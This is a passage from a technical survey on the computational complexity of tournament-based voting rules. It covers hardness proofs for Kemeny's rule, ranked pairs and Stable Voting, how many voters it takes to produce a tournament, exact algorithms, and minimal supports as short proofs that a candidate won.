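The proof of Θ₂ᵖ-hardness in Spakowski's *Completeness for Parallel Access to NP and Counting Class Separations* (2005) starts from the problem of deciding which of two graphs has the smaller minimum vertex cover. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link in a graph. A series of reductions leads from this problem to the question of whether some smallest feedback arc set contains every arrow into a given node. If one does, removing its arrows leaves nobody who beats the corresponding candidate, so some best ranking puts that candidate at the top.

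Kemeny's rule is hard even for some small fixed numbers of voters. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that deciding whether a given ranking is a best ranking under this rule is coNP-complete. Finding just one winner is also hard, because repeatedly finding and removing a winner would produce a best ranking, as with the Slater rule.

### Ranked pairs and the order of ties

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs, a rule that builds a ranking one pair at a time. It goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest and places each winner above the loser, unless this would complete a cycle with earlier decisions. In that case, it places the loser above the winner.

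In Example C, the method places *d* above *a*, *a* above *c*, and *b* above *c*. Placing *c* above *d* would complete a cycle, so the method places *d* above *c*. It then places *d* above *b* and *a* above *b*. The final ranking is *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, so *d* wins, whereas the Schulze winner is *b*.

If no two margins are equal, the method is fast, since each of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 steps only requires a search for a cycle. It is just as fast with ties if it considers equal margins in a fixed order. But a fixed order can favour some candidates because of their names. In a three-candidate cycle with equal margins, for example, the method reverses the contest that comes last in the order, so the loser of that contest wins overall.

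Tideman's original version avoids this by selecting every candidate who wins under some order of the ties. In Example B, five contests have a margin of 1. Their order affects how the method ranks *b*, *c* and *d*, but *a* always comes first because nobody beats *a*. In general, there may be exponentially many orders. Brill and Fischer (2012) proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that deciding whether some order makes a given candidate win is NP-complete.

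Their reduction starts from satisfiability. Each literal gets two candidates, which we can call the literal and its partner. Each clause gets one candidate, and the question is whether a further candidate *d* can win. The margins are as follows:

- Each literal beats the partner of the opposite literal by 4.
- Each partner beats its own literal by 2.
- Each literal beats the candidates of the clauses that contain it by 2.
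- Each clause candidate beats *d* by 2, and *d* beats every partner by 2.
- All other pairs tie.

The four candidates for a variable form a cycle with margins 4, 2, 4 and 2. The method applies the margins of 4 first, so it can place only one of the two partners above its own literal. The tie-breaking order determines which one, and we can treat that partner's literal as true.

For *d* to win, the method must place *d* above every clause candidate, although they all beat *d*. It does so only if a chain already leads from *d* to a partner, from the partner to its literal, and from the literal to the clause candidate. Such a chain can exist only if the clause contains a true literal. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, we can create all the necessary chains by choosing which contests to consider first. So *d* can win exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

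If all contests have the same margin, the problem is easy again. A ranking then results from some order exactly when each candidate beats the one directly below it, and the candidates at the top of such rankings form the top cycle. The hardness therefore comes from having both unequal margins, which force some decisions, and equal margins, which leave others open.

A ranking with a candidate at the top is a short proof that the candidate wins under ranked pairs, because anyone can check the ranking in polynomial time. For every *x* above *y*, a chain must lead down the ranking from *x* to *y* in which each margin is at least *y*'s margin over *x*. Recognising a ranked pairs winner is therefore in NP, while recognising a Kemeny winner probably is not. As with the Banks set, finding some winner is easy, because any order of the ties produces one. But Brill and Fischer also proved that deciding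 whether a given candidate is the only winner is coNP-complete.

### Stable Voting

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit proposed two rules that repeatedly remove candidates. The simpler one, Simple Stable Voting, goes through all ordered pairs of candidates *x* and *y*, from the largest margin of *x* over *y* to the smallest. It selects *x* from the first pair for which *x* would win if *y* were removed. The same procedure determines the winner without *y*, removing further candidates until only one is left. If all margins are different, there is exactly one winner.

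With three candidates, a Condorcet winner wins, and in a cycle the candidate with the narrowest loss wins. This makes Example C easy to work out.

| Pair | Margin | Winner without the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| *d* over *a* | 12 | *b* |
| *a* over *c* | 10 | *d* |
| *b* over *c* | 8 | *d* |
| *c* over *d* | 6 | *a* |
| *d* over *b* | 4 | *d* |

The procedure stops at the fifth pair and selects *d*.

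Stable Voting adds the condition that *x* must be undefeated. A candidate *y* defeats *x* if *y* beats *x* and every chain of wins from *x* back to *y* includes a margin smaller than *y*'s margin over *x*. In Example C, *b* and *d* are undefeated, and Stable Voting also selects *d*. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that the two rules always agree when all margins are different. Holliday and colleagues proved this for up to six candidates, but a SAT solver found a counterexample with seven.

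The number of contests a candidate wins is a poor predictor of the outcome. Dickey and colleagues give a tournament with 15 candidates in which a candidate who beats ten others loses under Simple Stable Voting, while the winner beats only one. In July 2026 they proved that winner determination is PSPACE-complete for both rules. As with the tournament equilibrium set, the problem is in PSPACE because the recursion is at most *m* levels deep.

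The hardness proof turns a quantified formula into a tournament in which candidate *C* wins if the formula is true and candidate *D* wins if it is false. Each variable gets a "true" candidate, a "false" candidate and a guard, and each clause gets one candidate. Removing a variable's "false" candidate sets the variable to true, and removing its "true" candidate sets it to false.

The largest margins are those of *C* and *D* over the "true" and "false" candidates, in the order the variables appear in the formula. If the first variable comes with "there is", *C*'s two margins are larger than *D*'s. The procedure checks whether *C* would win with the variable true, then with it false, and *C* wins if either check succeeds. If the variable comes with "for every", *D*'s margins are larger, so *D* wins if either value makes the rest of the formula false.

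The guards prevent the procedure from removing both the "true" and the "false" candidate of a variable. If both are removed while the guard remains, a guard wins, so neither *C* nor *D* can benefit from the second removal, and the procedure must move on to the next variable. Once every variable has a value, *C* wins if each clause candidate loses to one of the remaining "true" or "false" candidates, and *D* wins otherwise.

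In this tournament, the wins and losses represent the clauses and the sizes of the margins represent the quantifiers, so changing "for every" to "there is" reorders four margins without changing who beats whom. A formula with *v* variables and *k* clauses requires 3*v* + *k* + 2 candidates. The formula in the previous section, with three variables and two clauses, would need 13, compared with 32 in the reduction for the tournament equilibrium set.

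The problem therefore remains PSPACE-complete even when we know that the winner is one of two particular candidates. When there is only one winner, finding it is no easier than recognising it, unlike with the Banks set and ranked pairs, where finding a winner is easier.

Dickey and colleagues also wrote an exact solver that stores the winner for every subset of candidates it reaches. On random tournaments it is 10 to 100 times faster than an existing software package. It can handle only about 30 candidates, because 30 candidates have about a billion subsets and each further candidate doubles the time and memory. That limit is high enough for many of the polls on stablevoting.org, which uses Stable Voting.

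### Where the hardness comes from

The Borda, maximin, weighted uncovered set and Schulze rules all use vote counts and are in P, so using vote counts does not by itself make a rule hard. The hard rules involve a search over rankings, tie-breaking orders or sequences of removals, but a large number of possibilities is not enough to make a problem hard either. The Schulze method chooses among exponentially many chains, yet an algorithm can extend the strongest chains it has already found without reconsidering them. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Kemeny's rule, where the best order for one group of candidates may conflict with the best order for an overlapping group.

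## How the numbers of candidates and voters affect hardness

The reductions in the earlier sections let the number of candidates grow without limit, and often the number of voters as well. In practice, only one of the two may be large. A national election may have millions of voters and five candidates, while a program that merges the results of a few search engines has a handful of voters and thousands of candidates.

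### What counting the votes saves

A ranking of *m* candidates takes about *m* log₂ *m* bits to write down, so *n* ballots take about *nm* log₂ *m* bits. A weighted tournament has one vote count of about log₂ *n* bits for each pair of candidates, so it takes on the order of *m*² log *n* bits. With 20 candidates and a million voters, the ballots take about 100 million bits, the weighted tournament 3,800 and the ordinary tournament 190. Doubling the number of voters doubles the bits needed for the ballots but adds only one bit to each of the 190 vote counts.

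Once the votes are counted, the voters affect hardness only through the size of the counts. For Kemeny's rule, even this can affect the complexity class. The Θ₂ᵖ algorithm from the previous section needs the ballots as input, because a weighted tournament may allow exponentially many disagreement totals. Binary search over these totals still takes only polynomially many queries to an NP oracle, but each query depends on the earlier answers. This places the problem in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such queries, which contains Θ₂ᵖ.

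### How many voters it takes to produce a tournament

McGarvey proved that every tournament can arise from votes by using two voters for each pair of candidates. If *x* should beat *y*, one voter ranks *x*, then *y*, then everyone else in some order. The other voter ranks everyone else in the opposite order, then *x*, then *y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, and they disagree about every other pair. Combining these voters for all pairs of *m* candidates gives *m*(*m* − 1) voters, and the winner of each pair leads by exactly two votes. Removing any one voter makes the number of voters odd without changing the tournament, because each winner still leads by at least one vote.

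McGarvey's method usually uses far more voters than necessary. It takes 20 voters for Example A, but three voters with the rankings *abced*, *dbcea* and *eacdb* produce the same tournament, with every contest ending 2 to 1.

Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) review the later bounds on the number of voters needed to produce any tournament on *m* candidates in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that *m* + 2 voters are always enough, and Paul Erdős and Leo Moser lowered this in 1964 to a constant times *m*/log *m*. Stearns had already shown by counting that no bound of a smaller order is possible. There are 2^(*m*(*m*−1)/2) tournaments on *m* named candidates, but *n* voters can submit only (*m*!)^*n* combinations of rankings, so producing every tournament takes at least (*m* − 1)/(2 log₂ *m*) voters, which means at least 51 voters for 1,000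 candidates.

A fixed number of voters can produce only some tournaments. For 19 candidates, three voters can submit about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ combinations of rankings, fewer than the 3.0 × 10⁵¹ possible tournaments. For 50 candidates, three voters can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁷⁵ of the possible tournaments.

Counting does not determine the size of the smallest tournament that a given number of voters cannot produce. Three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven candidates. With eight candidates, there are 6,880 tournaments if those that differ only in the candidates' names are counted as one, and three voters cannot produce 96 of them. For five voters, the size of the smallest such tournament is still unknown, but Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) proved in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that it has between 13 and 22 candidates.

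They also settled the case of a tournament with 23 candidates, which Bachmeier and colleagues had abandoned after six weeks of computation. In this tournament, every candidate beats exactly 11 others, and any two candidates have exactly five opponents that both beat. Five voters cannot produce it, but they can if a single result is changed. Such balance seems to be rare in practice. Bachmeier and colleagues examined 354 tournaments from a library of real preference data and found that five voters were enough to produce 353 of them. Their program did not finish within a day on the remaining one, which has 242 candidates.

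### Proving hardness again for a fixed number of voters

A reduction proves that a rule is hard for five voters only if five voters can produce every tournament the reduction constructs. McGarvey's theorem does not guarantee this, because the number of voters in its construction grows with the number of candidates. In principle, a rule could be hard in general but easy for every fixed number of voters.

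To rule this out, Bachmeier and colleagues looked for small sets of voters that produce the tournaments used in existing reductions. Their basic tool is a pair of voters who agree on certain results and cancel each other out elsewhere. Suppose that every candidate in group *X*₁ should beat every candidate in *Y*₁, every candidate in *X*₂ should beat every candidate in *Y*₂, and so on, where no two groups overlap. One voter ranks the groups in the order *X*₁, *Y*₁, *X*₂, *Y*₂ and so on. The other reverses the order of the pairs and the order within each group, but still puts each *X* group directly above its *Y* group, so the two voters agree on exactly the required results.

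One more voter then decides all the pairs of candidates on which the other voters cancel out. If most of a tournament follows a single ranking and *k* pairs of voters can produce the exceptions, 2*k* + 1 voters are enough.

In the Banks set reduction, the single voter ranks the blockers first, then *d*, then the levels in order. Two kinds of results contradict this ranking:

- Everyone on a level beats that level's blocker. One pair of voters produces these results.
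- If two literals contradict each other, the later one beats the earlier one. In the three-clause example, both candidates for *p* beat the one for ¬*p*, and ¬*r* beats *r*. Another pair of voters produces these results.

Five voters therefore produce the whole 17-candidate tournament. (The three candidates on a clause's level no longer form a cycle, but the proof doesn't need one.) For other formulas, the second pair of voters works only if each variable's occurrences all come before, or all come after, those of its negation. Bachmeier and colleagues rewrite any formula to meet this condition by replacing each clause with six new ones.

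They treated five rules this way. The table also covers larger numbers of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change any margin.

| Rule | NP-hard for | Voters in the smallest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Banks set | odd numbers from 5 | two pairs and one more |
| Tournament equilibrium set | odd numbers from 7 | three pairs and one more |
| Slater rule | odd numbers from 7 | three pairs and one more |
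| Kemeny's rule | even numbers from 4, odd numbers from 7 | two pairs; three pairs and one more |
| Ranked pairs | even numbers from 8, odd numbers from 11 | four pairs; five pairs and one more |

Lampis used the same method to produce the tournaments in the Θ₂ᵖ-completeness proof for the Slater rule with seven voters. One voter ranks the clause blocks above all the variables' sections. Two others agree only that blocks *A*, *B* and *C* are above the clause blocks and that *D* is above *F*, which creates the cycle in each section. These three voters produce the tournament that would result if no clause contained any variable. The other four voters, in two pairs, correct the results between each clause's block and the sections of the variables it contains.

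The result for Kemeny's rule with four voters goes back to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2001. Bachmeier and colleagues give a shorter proof, which starts with any directed graph and puts a new candidate in the middle of every arrow. This does not change the size of the smallest feedback arc set, because removing either half of an arrow breaks the same cycles as removing the whole arrow. One pair of voters produces the arrows into the new candidates, the other pair produces the arrows out of them, and any two candidates without an arrow between them tie.

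### Three voters are enough for Slater and Kemeny

Dwork and colleagues also asked how hard it is to find a Kemeny ranking with three voters. The question stayed open for 25 years, until Madarasi and Peters independently proved in July 2026 that the problem is NP-hard. Together with the earlier result for even numbers of voters, this means the problem is hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards.

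Both new proofs start from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Adapting an old reduction to three voters would not have worked, because three voters cannot produce even some simple examples of Conitzer's tournaments.

In Peters's proof, which an OpenAI model found and Peters simplified, each node becomes six large blocks of similar candidates, *A* to *F*. Each block beats all the later ones, except that *D* beats *A*, *E* beats *B* and *F* beats *C*. Only two orders of the blocks reverse as few as three of these results. The order *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E*, *F* puts the node on the left side, and *D*, *A*, *E*, *B*, *F*, *C* puts it on the right.

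Each link adds two candidates. One causes fewer reversals if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other causes fewer if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions are possible exactly when the link has one end on each side, so a best ranking gives a maximum cut. Three voters who rank the blocks *AEFBCD*, *BDFACE* and *CDEABF* produce all the results between a node's blocks.

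Every contest in these tournaments ends 2 to 1, so Kemeny's rule and the Slater rule choose the same rankings. Madarasi also proved that recognising a winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete on such tournaments, which lowers the number of voters known to be enough for this hardness from Lampis's seven to three. With two voters, the best rankings under Kemeny's rule are exactly those that respect every pair on which the voters agree, so a candidate wins unless both voters prefer the same rival to that candidate. This can be checked in polynomial time, so three is the smallest possible number for Kemeny's rule unless P = NP.

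The difficulty also depends on how strongly the voters agree. If the winner of every contest has more than two thirds of the votes, the majority results contain no cycle, because each voter can agree with at most two of the three results in a three-candidate cycle. The results then form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking. Madarasi proved that the problem is hard as soon as this condition is relaxed. With nine voters, the problem is easy if every winner gets at least seven votes but NP-hard if some get only six.

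For the Banks set, these results leave the case of three voters open.

### Exact algorithms for few candidates

Fixing the number of candidates reduces hardness much more than fixing the number of voters. Dynamic programming can find a Slater ranking of 20 candidates by solving the problem once for each of the 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million groups of candidates, from the smallest to the largest, and storing the answers. Trying every ranking would mean checking 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

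Let *r*(*S*) be the fewest reversals in any ranking of the group *S*. A ranking with *x* at the top reverses every result in which a member of *S* beats *x*, and the rest of the ranking needs at least *r*(*S* without *x*) more reversals. For each possible *x*, the algorithm adds the number of members that beat *x* to *r*(*S* without *x*), and it takes the smallest sum as *r*(*S*).

In Example A, any four of the candidates can be ranked with one reversal. Putting *a* above the other four reverses one more result, *e*'s win over *a*, so the total is 2. The total is 3 with *b*, *c* or *e* at the top, and 4 with *d*. The last step therefore finds both the Slater winner, *a*, and the minimum number of reversals, 2. For Kemeny's rule, the algorithm adds up the margins of the reversed results instead of counting them.

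| Candidates | Rankings | Groups | Choices of a top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 million | 10.5 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 1.1 billion | 16 billion |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 trillion | 22 trillion |

A computer can handle 20 candidates in well under a second, while 40 would require terabytes of memory. The number of voters hardly matters once the votes have been counted. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on one chosen number, here the number of candidates *m*. Kemeny's rule is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters unless P equals NP, because it is already NP-hard with three voters.

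Storing an answer for each group also works for the tournament equilibrium set, because every step of its recursion applies the rule to a group of the original candidates. For the Banks set, an algorithm can go through all the groups, keep the transitive ones and check, for each, whether any candidate beats all its members.

A large tournament may still be easy to solve if it consists of small parts. In 2011 Felix Brandt, Markus Brill and Hans Georg Seedig published an algorithm that looks for groups of similar candidates, like those in Conitzer's proof. It replaces each group with a single candidate, finds the winning groups, then finds the winners within them. This gives the correct answer for rules such as the Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set, which always choose the best members of the best groups.

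Dickey and Terzoglou give the algorithm's running time for the tournament equilibrium set as O(*m*² + *m* · *f*(δ)), where δ is the size of the largest part that cannot be divided further and *f*(δ) is the time needed to solve a problem of that size. For example, if 100 candidates form ten groups of ten similar candidates, the algorithm solves at most eleven problems with ten candidates each, instead of one with 100. Bachmeier and colleagues found that many tournaments from real data can be divided in this way. If a tournament has no groups of similar candidates, however, δ equals *m* and the algorithm saves no time.

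### Tournaments described by a short program

So far the input has listed every result or ballot, but some tournaments have too many candidates for that. For example, the candidates could be all the ways to divide 20 people into groups, with those people voting between any two divisions. There are about 5 × 10¹³ divisions, but a short program can compute the result of any one contest.

*The Complexity of Kings* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Watanabe, 2005) studies tournaments in which the candidates are all the strings of ℓ bits and a polynomial-time program takes two strings and returns the winner. The input is only one candidate's name, and the question is whether that candidate is a king, meaning it is in the uncovered set. With ℓ = 100, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, too many for an algorithm to search exhaustively.

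A candidate *x* is a king if, for every rival *y* that beats *x*, some candidate *z* loses to *x* but beats *y*. Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this form, in which for every short string *y* there must be a short string *z* that makes a polynomial-time test succeed. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that recognising a king is Π₂ᵖ-complete for some programs that compute who beats whom. The same problem is in AC⁰ when the result of every match is written out in the input. With exponentially many candidates, the AND and OR gates in its circuit become the quantifiers "for every *y*" and "for some *z*".

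The proof turns a formula of the form "for every … there is …" into a tournament in which a particular candidate is a king exactly when the formula is true. The program defines only one tournament for each length of name, so the proof then combines the tournaments for exponentially many formulas into one, without changing whether any of these candidates is a king. The problem stays Π₂ᵖ-complete if a king may use chains of up to three wins, or any larger fixed number. If only direct wins count, the problem is in coNP, because a single candidate who beats *x* proves that the answer is no.

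Deciding whether there is a Condorcet winner also involves searching for the candidate. Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ*, for contests that a Boolean circuit decides. The question has the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y*", which places it in Σ₂ᵖ. They proved that it is also in a smaller class, S₂ᵖ, because there can be at most one Condorcet winner. A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can solve any problem in S₂ᵖ in expected polynomial time.

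In S₂ᵖ, the correct side can present short evidence that defeats anything the other side presents. If there is a Condorcet winner, its name is the evidence for yes. If there is none and no contest is tied, the evidence for no is a list of at most 2ℓ candidates such that every candidate loses to someone on the list. One can build this list by repeatedly choosing a candidate who beats at least half of the others remaining, then removing that candidate and everyone it beats. This removes everybody after at most ℓ choices. Each chosen candidate loses to someone, since there is no Condorcet winner, so adding one such opponent for each completes the list. With 10³⁰ candidates, a list of 200 is enough to refute any claim to be the Condorcet winner.

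The number of voters also affects hardness. Gilboa and colleagues define a version in which polynomially many voters decide each contest by majority, and show that it is Pᴺᴾ-complete with two voters. If both voters have strict rankings, a Condorcet winner must be at the top of both. An algorithm can therefore find each voter's favourite by asking an NP oracle about one bit of its name at a time. With more voters, the Condorcet winner need not be anybody's favourite, so this method no longer works.

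It is not known whether the version with voters is easier than the one in which a circuit may decide the contests arbitrarily. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that it may be, based on Stearns's lower bound. Some tournaments on 2^ℓ candidates require on the order of 2^ℓ/ℓ voters, far more than the polynomial number that their version allows.

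## The shortest proof that a candidate won, without weights

Besides how hard it is to recognise winners, the other main question about tournament solutions is how few results are enough to prove a win to someone who sees no others. Contet and colleagues answered it for several rules. The minimum is always *m* − 1 for the top cycle and the uncovered set, but it can be almost all the results for the Copeland rule.

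### Necessary winners and minimal supports

A partial tournament is a tournament with some results missing, and a completion is any way of filling them in. A candidate is a necessary winner under a given rule if the rule selects it in every completion. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced this idea in 2005 for elections in which voters have ranked only some of the candidates, as *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) recounts. Aziz and colleagues applied it to partial tournaments.

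Suppose we know only that *a* beat *b*, *c* and *d* in Example A. The other seven results can turn out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. In eight of these completions, *e* beats everyone, so the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland rule all select *e* alone. In the other 120, nobody has more wins than *a*, so *a* is a Copeland winner and therefore also belongs to the uncovered set and the top cycle. If we also know that *b* beat *e*, those eight completions are impossible, and *a* is a necessary winner under all three rules.

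A minimal support is a set of actual results that makes a candidate a necessary winner but stops doing so if we remove any one result. The certificate size is the number of results in the smallest minimal support. The four results above form a minimal support for *a* under each of the three rules.

Every winner has a minimal support, because we can start with the complete tournament and remove results until we can't remove another without losing the proof. But the support we end up with may depend on the order of removal. Under the Copeland rule, suppose we remove *a*'s win over *d* and then *e*'s win over *a*. The remaining eight results show that *a* has at least two wins and that nobody else can have more than two. Removing any of the eight would break this proof, so they are also a minimal support for *a*, even though the smallest one is half the size.

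Checking a support by going through all the completions would take exponential time, but polynomial-time algorithms can recognise necessary winners under all three rules without doing so. Lang and colleagues showed this for the top cycle in 2012, and Aziz and colleagues for the Copeland rule and the uncovered set. For the Banks set, the Slater rule and the tournament equilibrium set, recognising necessary winners is at least as hard as recognising ordinary winners, since a complete tournament has only itself as a completion.

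### Explaining an election to its voters

Contet and colleagues want to explain results to voters. They expect tournament solutions to stay limited to small, low-stakes elections until voters find them easier to understand. If all the vote counts were published, people with some technical skill could recompute the winners, but they might still not see why a candidate won. In a later paper, Contet and colleagues cite social science research which found that publishing all the information behind an algorithm's decision is not enough to make people trust it.

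Some researchers instead explain the result by deriving the winner from properties that a good voting rule should have, but this may give good reasons for several different winners. Others give voters statistics about the ballots, which may not be enough to establish who won. A minimal support does establish that the candidate won, and it contains nothing superfluous.

The idea comes from research on explaining the output of AI classifiers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that forces the classifier to give its output. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could produce a different output. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) describes the first kind as answering "Why?" and the second as answering "Why not?", and shows how to get each kind from the other. Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every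 contrastive one, since otherwise the output could change while the features that force it stayed the same. For example, if *b* and *c* had both lost to *e* in Example A, *e* would have beaten everyone and so covered *a*. Every proof that *a* is uncovered must therefore include either *b*'s win over *e* or *c*'s win over *e*.

In *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Scoring Rules in Voting*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2024) treated a voting rule as a classifier that takes the ballots as input and outputs the winner. They later judged that abductive and contrastive explanations are often too large and unstructured for ordinary users. Minimal supports apply the same method to tournaments, where the explanations have a simpler structure.

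Nobody has yet shown that minimal supports help real voters. Contet and colleagues, who introduced minimal supports, left testing them on voters to future work. They cite an experiment by Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus in which participants who were less satisfied became more willing to accept the winner when given explanations. Those explanations used features of the ballots, such as candidates' scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about minimal supports. The idea that a smaller support is easier to understand is also an assumption.

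### The top cycle: a tree of wins

Contet and colleagues proved that every minimal support for a member *w* of the top cycle is a tree of wins rooted at *w*, so exactly one chain of wins leads from *w* to each other candidate.

First, a set of results makes *w* a necessary winner exactly when *w* can reach everyone through wins in the set. If it can, the same chains of wins exist in every completion. If it cannot, let *R* consist of *w* and everyone *w* can reach through wins in the set. In the set, no member of *R* beats an outsider, because that outsider would then be in *R* too. So there is a completion in which every member of *R* loses to every outsider. In that completion *w* cannot reach any outsider, so it is not in the top cycle.

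The second step is to find the size of a minimal support. If we start from *w*, follow the wins in the set, and keep only the result that first leads to each new candidate, we get a tree in which *w* has no losses and everyone else has exactly one. This tree already connects *w* to everyone, so a minimal support cannot contain any other results. Each result is a loss for exactly one candidate, so every minimal support has exactly *m* − 1 results. Removing results in a different order may lead to a different tree of the same size.

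In Example A, *d* has only one win but is in the top cycle. One minimal support for *d* consists of *d*'s win over *b*, *b*'s wins over *c* and *e*, and *e*'s win over *a*.

Contet and colleagues also turn such trees into verbal explanations, using the other definition of the top cycle, as the smallest nonempty group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If *d* were outside this group, *b* would be outside too, because *d* beat *b*. Then *c* and *e* would be outside because *b* beat them, and *a* would be outside because *e* beat *a*. That would leave the group empty, which contradicts the definition.

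### The uncovered set: a tree of depth two

For the uncovered set, Aziz and colleagues proved that a candidate *w* is a necessary winner exactly when the known results contain a chain of one or two wins from *w* to every other candidate.

Such chains are sufficient. They are also necessary, because if the known results contain no such chain from *w* to *y*, we can complete the tournament so that *y* covers *w*. Let *y* beat *w*. For every third candidate *z*, the known results do not include both a win by *w* over *z* and a win by *z* over *y*. If *w*'s win over *z* is known, let *y* beat *z*. Otherwise, let *z* beat *w*. Now *y* beats *w* and everyone that *w* beats, so *w* is not in the uncovered set.

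A minimal support again has exactly *m* − 1 results. Any set that makes *w* a necessary winner can be reduced to all of *w*'s wins in the set and, for each remaining candidate, one loss to somebody *w* beat. This leaves one loss for each of the *m* − 1 rivals, and *w* still reaches all of them in at most two wins.

The depth-two search that tests whether *w* is uncovered also builds the tree in O(*m*²) steps, if the algorithm records which result first led to each candidate. For the top cycle, the search continues until it has reached every candidate. Finding a winner without knowing the results in advance can require looking at many more results. In Example A, the search produces the following trees.

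| Winner | Rule | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | uncovered set | *a* beats *b*, *c*, *d* | *b* beats *e* | – |
| *e* | uncovered set | *e* beats *a*, *d* | *a* beats *b*, *c* | – |
| *d* | top cycle | *d* beats *b* | *b* beats *c*, *e* | *e* beats *a* |

All three trees have four results. In the tree for *e*, *e* beat *a* and *d*, so neither of them covers *e*. Neither *b* nor *c* covers *e* either, because both lost to *a*, which *e* beat.

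A winner may have several minimal supports of the same size. Candidate *a* has six for the uncovered set. One consists of *a*'s wins over *b* and *d* and *b*'s wins over *c* and *e*, and omits *a*'s win over *c*. Contet and colleagues prefer trees that reach each candidate by the shortest possible chain, since these are easier to follow. The algorithm above always finds such a tree.

Another minimal support for *e* consists of the four results that prove *e* is a Banks winner, namely *e*'s win over *a* and *a*'s wins over *b*, *c* and *d*. This support reaches *d* in two steps, through *a*, even though *e* beat *d* directly. Any proof of a Banks win also proves that the candidate is uncovered, so it must have at least *m* − 1 results.

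### The Copeland rule: counting losses

A proof that *w* is a Copeland winner must show that no rival has more wins than *w*. In the worst completion for *w*, *w* loses all its missing matches and the rival wins all of its own. Then *w*'s score is its number of known wins, and the rival's score is *m* − 1 minus its known losses. So *w* is a necessary winner exactly when, for every rival, *w*'s known wins and the rival's known losses add up to at least *m* − 1.

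Let *s* be *w*'s Copeland score in the full tournament. A support contains at most *s* wins by *w*, so it contains at least *m* − 1 − *s* losses for each of the *m* − 1 rivals. Since each result is a loss for only one candidate, the support has at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 1 − *s*) results.

If *w* lost at least one match, a support of exactly this size exists. It contains all *s* wins by *w*, which give each beaten rival one loss, and just enough other losses to bring each rival's total to *m* − 1 − *s*. These losses exist because no rival has more than *s* wins. Building the support also takes O(*m*²) steps.

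If *w* beat everyone, the formula gives zero, but the certificate size is *m* − 1. The *m* − 1 wins by *w* are enough. A support with fewer of these wins would still need at least one loss for every rival, and so at least *m* − 1 results.

In Example A, *a* has three wins, so each of its four rivals needs one known loss and the certificate size is 4 × 1 = 4. The wins of *a* supply the losses for *b*, *c* and *d*, and a win over *e* by either *b* or *c* supplies the fourth. The same four results prove that *a* is uncovered.

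These four results do not prove that *a* is the only Copeland winner. If *e* had beaten *a*, *c* and *d*, for example, *e* would also have three wins. Ruling out ties requires showing one more loss for each rival, which takes eight results instead of four.

When several supports have the smallest possible size, Contet and colleagues prefer the one with the most wins by *w*. For the Copeland rule, this preference matters only if *w* beat everyone. In that case, a support may replace one of *w*'s wins with the same rival's loss to somebody else, and then it no longer shows that *w* is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, every smallest support contains all of *w*'s wins, since leaving one out would require an additional loss for every rival.

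### Why close scores need long proofs

In the earlier example, where *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t* are in a circle and each beats the next two, every candidate has two wins, so all five are Copeland winners. The certificate size is 4 × 2 = 8, so a proof for *p* needs eight of the tournament's ten results, all except *p*'s losses to *s* and *t*. Proving that *p* is uncovered takes only four results: *p*'s wins over *q* and *r*, and *r*'s wins over *s* and *t*.

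The gap widens as the number of candidates grows. With 101 candidates who each have 50 wins, proving that one of them is a Copeland winner takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 of the 5,050 results, while proving that the same candidate is uncovered takes 100.

The 5,000 results consist of *w*'s 50 wins and all 4,950 matches between its rivals. None can be left out. If a single match between two rivals had gone the other way, one of them would have 51 wins and *w* would no longer be a Copeland winner. If one of *w*'s wins had been a loss, *w* would have only 49 wins. The proof can omit only *w*'s 50 losses, because reversing them would only help *w*.

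The certificate becomes shorter as the winner's lead grows. With 101 candidates, each additional win shortens it by 100 results, until the winner has lost only once.

| Winner's Copeland score | Results needed for the Copeland rule | Share of all 5,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 60 | 4,000 | 79% |
| 75 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 99 | 100 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 2% |

Certificates can be long even without exact ties. If coin tosses decide all the matches, the highest of the 101 scores is typically around 62, and the proof still takes about 3,800 results.

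Under the Copeland rule, *w*'s wins prove that its score is high but not that it is the highest. The proof must also show enough of each rival's losses to limit that rival's score. For the uncovered set and the top cycle, one well-chosen loss per rival is enough. If *w* beat *z* and *z* beat *y*, then *w* reaches *y* in two steps, however many other matches *y* won.

Chains also leave more choice about which results to show. Suppose the 101 candidates stand in a circle and each beats the next 50. Then *w* has only one minimal support for the Copeland rule, but many for the uncovered set. *w* beats 50 candidates and can reach one of the others through any of these 50, another through any of 49 of them, and so on down to the last, which it can reach through only one. Multiplying these choices gives 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ minimal supports, even if we count only those that include all of *w*'s wins.

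### The same certificate size for every winner

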